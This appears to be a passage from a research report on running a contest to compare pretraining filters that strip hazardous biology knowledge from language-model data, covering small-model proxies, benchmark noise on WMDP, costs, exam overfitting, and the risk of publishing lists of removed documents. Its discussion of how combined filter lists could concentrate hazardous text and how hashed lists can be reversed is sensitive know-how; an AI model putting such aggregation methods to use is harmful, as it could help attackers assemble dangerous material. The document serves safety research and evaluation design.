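*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (December 2025) is a more sceptical test of small runs. The researchers built 23 training sets, or recipes. Ten were different mixtures of the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, and six of those left out one source entirely. Three were well-known web corpora, six were blends of higher- and lower-quality text from RedPajama-V2, and four were versions of DCLM-Baseline with different rules on repetition.

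Researchers trained small models with 70 to 125 million parameters on each recipe and checked whether the recipes ranked in the same order when used to train models with 774 million to 1 billion parameters. They tuned the larger models separately for each recipe, because a company would do the same before an expensive run. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

With ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. On many individual kinds of text and benchmarks, it was close to zero or negative. In one case, slightly increasing the learning rate reversed the order of DCLM-Baseline and a more strictly deduplicated version of it.

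The researchers explain this by looking at a single training step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the training data, v the gradient of the loss on the test text, H the curvature of the test loss and η the learning rate. Then

change in test loss ≈ −η(v · g) + (η²/2)gᵀHg

The first term is the benefit of moving in a direction that also helps on the test text, and the second is the harm from overshooting. Suppose v · g is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.9 for dataset B, while gᵀHg is 8 for A and 2 for B. With η = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.06 on A and 0.08 on B, so B looks better. With η = 0.01, it falls by 0.0096 on A and 0.0089 on B, so A looks better.

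To fix this, the researchers trained the small models with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, 10 to 100 times smaller than usual. This made the overshoot matter little and raised the rank correlation above 0.92 for all three families of small models. Models trained this way learn too slowly to be useful as products, but they better predict which data will suit a large, well-tuned model. The researchers also proved a version of this result for a much simpler type of model.

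This remedy might help to screen hazard filters, because organisers could measure the loss on text from the forget domain in the same way. But the more alike two datasets are, the smaller the learning rate has to be, and below a certain point the computer rounds the updates to zero. This limit matters for hazard filters because two of them may leave training sets that are more than 90% identical. None of the 23 recipes provides a comparison this close, since even the six that omit a source remove a whole type of writing instead of a narrow subject.

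The similarity of the filtered datasets also has an advantage, because one set of hyperparameters will probably suit them all about equally well. *DataComp-LM* offers some support for using a fixed recipe, since its three test corpora ranked in the same order under all five combinations of learning rate and weight decay tried on 1B-1x models. But those corpora differed much more than datasets produced by two hazard filters would, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

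### How filtering changes with model size

The October 2026 study of protein models by Maiwald and colleagues is the clearest evidence of what a small model can miss. They tested the effect of removing viral proteins in three ways:

- Filling in hidden parts of viral proteins, measured by loss, showed the effect of the filter at every size from 8 million parameters to 3 billion.
- Predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch each other showed a clear effect from 150 million parameters upwards.
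- Predicting the effects of mutations showed a clear effect only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters.

A contest that used mutation prediction and models with up to 150 million parameters would have shown no clear effect from the filter. At 3 billion parameters, the same kind of filter lowered the rank correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results by 0.124.

The filter worsened predictions most for the virus families that the unfiltered model predicted well. In the largest model with one of the broadest filters, retroviruses alone accounted for about 78% of the total rise in loss. The same filter had almost no effect on results for mutations in the influenza family. This suggests that a hazard contest should publish scores for each category of question as well as the average, because a filter may appear weak in a category that the unfiltered model predicted poorly.

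Maiwald and colleagues also compared filters of different breadth. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. The broadest filter had the larger effect at every model size where they trained both, and its advantage grew with size. Small models therefore ranked these two filters correctly. But this was an easy test because the broadest filter removed everything the narrowest did and more, whereas filters from competing entrants would overlap only partly.

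Experiments on language models support the same conclusion, since token removal was harder to undo than document filtering at every size Glarou and Jaggi tried. But nobody seems to have ranked a varied set of hazard filters on small language models and checked whether the ranking holds on large ones. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each setting, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes.

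The amount of training matters as well as model size. At 650 million parameters, the effect of filtering on viral proteins was still growing when training stopped. A contest that trains its models on few tokens may therefore underestimate the effect of every filter.

### How much of a score is luck

An exam samples only some of the questions that someone could ask about a subject. If a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, the standard error of its score on n questions is

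√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that scores 35% on EleutherAI's 868-question exam, the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65/868), or 1.6 percentage points. The model could easily score 3 points higher or lower on another exam of the same length.

Two models tested on the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, so some of the noise cancels when their scores are compared. The standard error of the difference is roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of questions and d is the share that exactly one of the two models gets right. With d at 30%, it is 1.9 points. If the noise in the two scores were independent, it would be 2.3 points, or √2 times the standard error of a single score. A gap between two filters should be about twice the 1.9-point standard error, or nearly 4 points, before anyone takes it seriously. The best and worst of EleutherAI's four filters were 2.8 points apart.

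Correcting for guessing makes the error look larger. EleutherAI's baseline is 18 points above chance, so a standard error of 1.9 points in the difference between two filters becomes about 10 percentage points of removal, more than the 8-point gap between the weak and strong filters.

Detecting a 1-point difference between two filters would take about 12,000 questions, but WMDP's biology exam has only 1,273. Writing that many new questions would be expensive, and an expert would need to check that each one reveals nothing dangerous. A contest could more realistically report differences this small as ties.

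The tests of harmless biology are just as noisy. MMLU has 14,042 questions, or about 250 per subject, so high-school and college biology together have roughly 500. By the same formula, the standard error of a difference is about 2.4 points. If the rules capped the drop in accuracy at 2 points, a filter that did no damage would appear to break the cap about one time in five. Organisers could reduce this problem with more biology questions, or by capping the increase in loss on biology preprints instead, which is measured on far more data.

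Random variation between training runs adds to these errors, because two models trained on the same data with different random seeds will not score exactly the same. The organisers acknowledge in *DataComp-LM* that they could not explore this variation sufficiently, but they treat a 1-point CORE difference between two deduplication methods at 1B-1x as within the normal range. The paper also gives CORE scores of 30.2, 31.1 and 31.7 for DCLM-Baseline at that scale in different experiments, although changes to the dataset may explain part of the spread. These CORE results do not show how much a hazard score varies between runs.

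Suppose a filter's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one run per filter, the difference between two filters' scores then has a standard error of 1.4 points from this variation alone. Averaging three runs per filter reduces this to 0.8. Three runs of one filter are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably, because the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. With five filters and a baseline, organisers could pool the six sets of three runs. If the variation is similar in all six, the true standard deviation should be between about 0.7 and 1.7 times the pooled estimate.

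### What a contest would cost

Training five filters' datasets and a baseline three times each takes 18 runs. The table uses the chip-hours in *DataComp-LM* and the H100 price that Maiwald and colleagues assume, $4 per hour.

| Scale | H100 hours per run | Hours for 18 runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B-1x | 240 | 4,320 | $17,000 |
| 7B-1x | 3,700 | 66,600 | $266,000 |
| 7B-2x | 7,300 | 131,400 | $526,000 |
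| 7B, 550 billion tokens | about 14,500 | about 262,000 | about $1 million |

The last row assumes that time rises in proportion to the number of tokens. EleutherAI gives a figure of about 15,600 hours for a run of this length, which is close enough to suggest the estimate is sound. The 7B-2x contest would take about three weeks with 256 chips.

A university group could probably afford to run the contest at 1B-1x, but the exam would show almost nothing at that scale. At 7B-1x, models can score somewhat above chance if the organisers use DCLM-Baseline and good training settings. The 7B-2x scale looks like the best compromise. It costs half as much as copying EleutherAI's token budget, and the DCLM-Baseline model at that scale scored higher on MMLU than EleutherAI's unfiltered model.

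These figures exclude the costs of filtering, failed runs and staff. The retraining tests would add little to the total. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of EleutherAI's retraining runs took close to 10 hours on an H200, a slightly newer chip, and would cost about $50.

Organisers could save money by running the baseline three times and each filter once. This would take 8 runs instead of 18 and cost about $234,000 at 7B-2x. But three baseline runs would give only a rough idea of the variation, so it would be hard to separate filters with similar scores. A group with one new filter could spend about $60,000 by training a single model and comparing it with EleutherAI's released baseline.

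### Cheaper substitutes

The loss on text from the forget domain is the most promising substitute for an exam. It combines a little evidence from every token, so it can detect changes too small to alter a model's answers. The protein study supports using it with small models, because the loss showed the filter's effect at model sizes where mutation prediction did not. The same result shows that the loss can rise before the model gets clearly worse at a practical task, so a small rise is evidence that the filter had some effect, but not that the finished model would be less useful to an attacker.

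Another option is to test the classifier on labelled documents without training a language model. But a classifier's score on this test may not predict how well the filter works. In Anthropic's experiment, the filter that included the best-scoring classifier produced the worst result. *DataComp-LM* found a similar mismatch when it compared quality filters with human judgements. AskLLM, which prompts a language model, scored a good document above a bad one about 82% of the time. The best and worst fastText filters both did so about 73% of the time. Yet AskLLM's data gave a CORE score of about 28.5, while data from several fastText filters gave more than 31.

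Labelling documents works much better than training models for checking recall on the real corpus. A random sample of 1,000 documents that EleutherAI's keyword list let through would contain, on average, 1 hazardous document if the list's recall is about 91%, and 10 if it is about 51%. Labelling a few thousand documents would therefore distinguish between these two figures, which training five large models did not do. The labels would have to be very accurate, because a labeller that wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents would flag about 10 in every 1,000 even if none were hazardous.

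An audit of the dataset can also reveal side effects. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested seven filters that developers have used to remove toxic or low-quality text. They took five samples of about 100,000 web documents each, found the people named in them and looked up their gender and origin in a database. For each filter, they then measured how much of the text mentioning each group it removed.

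A list of offensive words removed 2.3% for Western men and 4.2% for Western women. A quality filter based on web pages popular with Reddit users removed more for Western men (44.6%) than for Western women (33.1%). Stranisci and Hardmeier found these differences without training a model, and also found that the filters removed quite different material.

A hazard-filtering contest could sort the removed documents by subject and publish the share lost from each, such as immunology, public health or farming. This audit would quickly expose a filter that deletes pandemic news because it mentions a virus. But it can't show how much the deletions reduce what a model learns. For example, EleutherAI's keyword list deleted a lot of harmless text with little effect on the models' general scores.

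These methods would work best as a screening round. Organisers could audit all five filters, label a sample of what each one kept, and train three models per filter at 1B-1x to compare their losses on hazardous and harmless biology. They could then train three models at 7B-2x for the baseline and for each of the best two filters. The two rounds of training would take about 70,000 chip-hours and cost $280,000, just over half the cost of doing all the training at 7B-2x.

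The screening round might eliminate the filter that would have worked best in a large model. For another $88,000, the organisers could also pick one eliminated filter at random and train three 7B-2x models on the data it produces. If that filter beat the finalists, they would know not to rely on small models for screening next time.

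## Overfitting to the test and publishing what was removed

A contest between hazard filters has two problems that a contest between quality filters mostly avoids. First, an entrant can build a filter that removes the text needed to answer the test questions but leaves much of the hazardous subject matter in the dataset. Second, if entrants publish their filtered datasets, as they are asked to in DataComp-LM, anyone can compare them with the public pool to find the documents that were removed as hazardous.

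### How a filter can fit the exam

EleutherAI drew its keyword list from WMDP's collection of hazard-related papers and then tested its models on WMDP's exam, which takes some of its questions from the same papers. The collection also supplied examples for the classifier, text for the retraining tests and abstracts for the open-book questions. Nearly all the study's evidence on hazardous knowledge therefore depends on one group's choice of papers.

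An exam overstates how much a filter removes if the filter catches text that answers the exam questions more often than it catches other text on the subject. Suppose the exam covers a tenth of the facts in a subject, and a filter keeps 90% of those facts out of the model but only 50% of the rest. Judged by the exam, the filter removed 90% of the subject, but it actually removed 54%. If the filter catches both kinds of text equally well, the score is accurate, even if every example used to build the filter came from the exam's source papers.

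Broad keywords are less likely to cause this problem than narrow ones. EleutherAI published a random sample of 100 keywords. The sample includes "coronaviruses", which would catch pages by almost anyone writing about the subject, and the name of a commercial staining kit, which would catch little except papers that used the kit.

The inflation in Deep Ignorance was probably small. The keyword list caught 98% of the hazard-related documents in a test set made from other papers, and the team limited its tuning of the classifier to avoid overfitting. A list that removes over 8% of web documents is also too broad to have been tailored to a few hundred exam answers. But the test papers came from the same collection as the rest, so this evidence doesn't show that the filter catches hazardous biology that WMDP's developers left out.

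The overlap probably made the filters look worse in the retraining tests, because the retraining text included papers that the question writers had used. Training on those papers should restore exam scores faster than training on other papers on the subject.

WMDP's developers could check for overfitting directly by testing whether filtering lowered scores more on exam questions whose source papers were used for the keyword list than on the other questions. Nobody else can do this, because the developers have not said which paper each question came from.

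Entrants can also overfit by testing repeatedly, even if they never see the source papers. Suppose a group trains a model on the output of each of ten equally good filters and submits the filter whose model scores lowest on the 868-question exam. If any two of the models disagree on 30% of the questions, the lowest score will be about 2 points below the average by luck. With a baseline 18 points above chance, that adds about 11 percentage points to the filter's removal score. Ten runs at the 7B-2x scale would cost about $290,000, which would deter most groups but not a well-funded one.

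### What the existing ban misses

DataComp-LM lets entrants use test data only for evaluation and decontamination (finding and removing copies of test questions in the training data). In a quality contest, a leaked question can raise a model's score, so decontamination helps prevent cheating.

Exact copies of benchmark text seem to be rare and to have little effect. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a new pretraining corpus, scanned about 62 million documents for text from nine benchmarks. MMLU had the most matches, in 117 documents. DataComp-LM removed suspected copies of MMLU questions from DCLM-Baseline and retrained a 7B model, whose MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) deleted every document that shared 13 consecutive words with a test, about 0.13% of 630 million. It then trained new models and concluded that contamination did not explain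 the benefit of its data-selection method.

A hazard contest reverses the incentive, because removing text related to the exam improves an entrant's hazard score. An entrant could abuse the exception for decontamination by deleting every page that loosely resembles a WMDP question. The organisers can close this loophole by decontaminating the pool themselves before they train the baseline, and then forbidding entrants to use the exam questions for any purpose.

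The ban covers only test data from the evaluation tasks, so it would still allow the use of WMDP's papers. Scans for copied text would not detect a filter built from those papers, because a question usually restates a paper's finding in different words.

Some overfitting would be almost impossible to police. A large language model released after WMDP may have been trained on the benchmark's questions. If an entrant uses such a model to label documents, that training could influence the labels without the entrant intending it.

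### Making the exam harder to fit

The organisers could ban all of WMDP's papers, but entrants would lose the best public set of labelled examples. It would be better for WMDP's developers to release a version without the papers behind the questions. Entrants could still learn what hazardous biology looks like, and the organisers could check compliance by requiring entrants to list their training examples. The cleaned set would still reflect the developers' view of the subject, so a filter could do well on the exam and still miss topics the developers overlooked.

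Hidden questions would prevent entrants from choosing filters by their exam scores if the organisers tested each entry only once. WMDP's developers already have 122 unpublished biology questions, but that is too few to rank filters unless their scores differ by about 10 points, because the standard error of the difference between two filters would be about 5 points. If the hidden questions came from the same papers as the public ones, the organisers also couldn't use them to detect a filter fitted to those papers.

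Li and colleagues created WMDP partly because developers' private evaluations were unavailable to outside researchers and covered only a few specific routes to misuse. A contest could avoid relying entirely on private tests by keeping the public exam available for development and using hidden questions only for the final ranking.

The strongest remedy is a second exam, written by different experts from different sources. It would detect a filter fitted to WMDP's papers as well as one fitted to its questions. WMDP cost over $200,000 for 4,157 questions, or about $48 each, so 900 new questions might cost at least $43,000. The new experts might define the subject differently, in which case every filter would do somewhat worse on their exam, so the organisers should look for unusually large drops. If most filters' removal rates fall by 5 to 10 percentage points between the exams and one filter's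 falls by 30, that filter has probably overfitted.

The organisers could also keep one subtopic secret. They would publish a definition of the forget domain that covers it, but provide no examples from it, and then test whether the filters had removed it anyway. WMDP's six biology topics are already public, so this would require new questions. To be fair, the subtopic would also have to be one that a reasonable reader of the definition would expect. A medical contest could easily do this, for instance by defining the domain as clinical medicine and leaving skin diseases out of the examples.

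Combining the cleaned set of papers, a decontaminated pool and a hidden second exam seems best. The organisers could test whether the second exam is needed by building a deliberately overfitted filter, which removes only documents that closely resemble the papers behind WMDP's questions. If it did well on WMDP and badly on the second exam, they would know that WMDP alone can't rank filters. This would take one extra training run, which costs about $29,000 at 7B-2x.

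### How dangerous the list of removed documents is

I think a collection of hazardous documents can be dangerous even if they are all public, because finding the relevant pages takes time and expertise. Li and colleagues argue that assembling sensitive information into a dataset would make attackers more capable, and they designed WMDP around proxy knowledge for this reason. The obvious defence of publishing the removed documents is that they are all on the public web already, and the DataComp-LM team gave a similar reason for not holding a formal ethics review of its pool. How dangerous a collection is depends on how much harmless text is mixed in.

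Nearly all of the list of removed documents would be harmless with current filters. EleutherAI's keyword filter removed about 35 million web documents, of which perhaps 11% contained even proxy knowledge. The team's most selective filter removed about 3.9 million. Shilov and colleagues say that getting good labels at scale is a critical challenge for filtering, so other entrants' lists would probably be noisy too.

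A contest is meant to produce better filters, though, and a better filter produces a more useful list. A contest also produces many lists, which people could combine. Suppose 1% of a corpus is hazardous, and each filter catches 90% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 15% of one filter's list would be hazardous. If three such filters make independent mistakes, about 98% of the documents that appear on all three lists would be hazardous. Real filters share many mistakes, such as flagging pandemic news, so the figure would be lower, but combining lists would still remove much of the harmless text.

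The list could also help someone undo a filter by retraining a model on the removed documents. For proxy biology, it may not add much, because researchers can already apply to download WMDP's papers, which restored more knowledge than the documents EleutherAI's classifier rated most hazardous.

The list would also be unreviewed. Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled information from their questions before releasing them. No team could do the same for millions of web pages, so the list from a filter aimed at proxy biology might include a few pages that are dangerous in themselves. If the organisers later learned of such a page, they could ask the DataComp-LM team to delete it from the pool, since the team accepts takedown requests by web address, but they could not recall copies of the list.

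For a medical contest, the organisers can safely publish the list. For proxy biology, the risk seems small, but some restrictions are justified because publication is irreversible. Organisers should never publish a list produced by a filter for real weapons knowledge.

### What outsiders could still check

The organisers have to balance this risk against the main benefit of an open contest, which is that outsiders can check the results.

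| What the organisers release | What an outsider can verify | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The whole filtered pool | The training run, the hazardous text the filter missed and the harmless text it removed | The full list |
| Complete working code, including the classifier | The same, after rerunning the filter | The full list and a tool for searching other text |
| Only the documents used in training, drawn at random from the filtered pool | The training run and a sample of what the filter missed | Little about single pages, more about whole websites |
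| Hashed identifiers of removed documents, made with a secret key | That nobody has changed the list since | The length of the list |
| The full data, to approved applicants | Everything, if the organisers approve the application | The full list, if an applicant leaks it |
| The trained models, with the organisers running the filters | The models' scores and their resistance to retraining | Perhaps a rough way to find similar documents |

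DataComp-LM's rule accepts either the dataset or working code, but releasing the code would not keep the list of removed documents secret, because rerunning EleutherAI's two-stage filter would cost only about $12,000 at $4 per chip-hour. Someone with the code and classifier could also run them on newer web pages or a collection of scientific papers, so code can reveal more than a fixed list. Withholding the classifier would prevent this, but outsiders could then only read the method, not reproduce the result.

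Hashing the document identifiers gives the list little protection. A hash function turns each identifier into a code that is hard to reverse, but DCLM-Baseline has only about 3 billion documents, so anyone could hash all their identifiers and look for matches. At a million hashes per second, this would take less than an hour. Adding a secret key to each identifier before hashing prevents the attack, but then only someone with the key can check which documents are on the list. An auditor with the key could still confirm that the organisers had handed over the original list, then label a random sample from it. A sample of 1,000 documents would be enough to estimate a precision of 11% to within about 2 percentage points.

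Publishing only the training documents hides what a filter removed much better than publishing the whole filtered pool. At 7B-1x, a model needs about 4% of the text left in DCLM-Baseline after filtering. If the organisers draw that text at random, a missing page is far more likely to have been left out of the draw than removed by the filter. Even across ten entries, a page that no filter removed would have about a 66% chance of appearing in none of the training sets. Outsiders could still retrain the exact model and search its data for hazardous text that the filter missed, but they could not count the harmless documents that the filter removed.

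The random draw only partly hides what the filter removed. A website with 10,000 pages in the pool should contribute about 400 to a training set, so if none appear, the filter probably removed the whole site. Keeping the rest of the training text identical between runs reduces noise, but it conflicts with the random draw. If every entry starts from the baseline's documents and replaces only the flagged ones, comparing the two training sets reveals exactly which of the baseline's documents the filter removed. The organisers would have to choose between reducing noise and better hiding the list of removed documents.

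Giving people access to the removed documents on application, as WMDP's developers already do with their papers, lets critics examine them in detail. But someone has to judge the applications, and one careless recipient could release everything.

If the organisers run the filters themselves, entrants submit code and don't need to publish their data, and the organisers can use the hidden exam without showing it to anyone. Outsiders would have to trust the organisers to run the filters correctly, but could test the trained models if the organisers released them.

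Releasing the models might still reveal something about the forget domain. A filtered model should predict hazardous text unusually badly compared with the baseline, so an outsider could run both models on new documents and look for those with large gaps. EleutherAI's released models already make this possible. It is unclear how well this would work, and running two 7B models on a whole corpus would take a large share of the compute needed to train one.

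For medicine, full release is best. For proxy biology, the organisers should run the filters, release the trained models, publish a keyed list, and let a few approved reviewers see the removed documents. The reviewers could then publish the filter's precision and the share of text it removed from each subject, without naming any documents. A hazard track could also show how much of each entry outsiders had been able to check, just as DataComp-LM marks entries without open data or code.

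### Who could host and pay for it

Much of the hosting already exists. According to *DataComp-LM*, Common Crawl hosts DCLM-Pool and DCLM-Baseline, and Hugging Face also hosts DCLM-Baseline and the smaller competition pools. The team is responsible for maintaining them and does not plan to update the main pool, so that entries stay comparable. It also hopes the pool will help people who study "ways to make internet-scale datasets safer", which is encouraging for a hazard track, though the team isn't offering to run one.

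EleutherAI has the most relevant experience, and it names standards for managing the risks of open-weight models as an area for future work. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in Deep Ignorance, could run the hidden exam and the retraining tests. Both helped build a filter that would be an obvious entry, so if they organised the contest, they should include it as an unranked reference.

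The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that led the development of WMDP with the company Scale AI, already distributes the hazard-related papers and could prepare the cleaned version. Another group should write the contest's second exam, because it must be independent of WMDP.

The screening and final training rounds would cost about $280,000. The second exam and the deliberately overfitted filter would bring the total to at least $350,000, excluding staff, failed runs and the organisers' own filtering costs. For comparison, EleutherAI did all its pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract and developed its filters on chips donated by CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company.

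The natural funders to approach are those that have supported similar work. DataComp-LM had support from the Allen Institute for AI, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation, among others, and received time on German supercomputers. None of these organisations appears to have said it would fund a hazard track. Grants of computing time would be especially useful, since training accounts for most of the cost.
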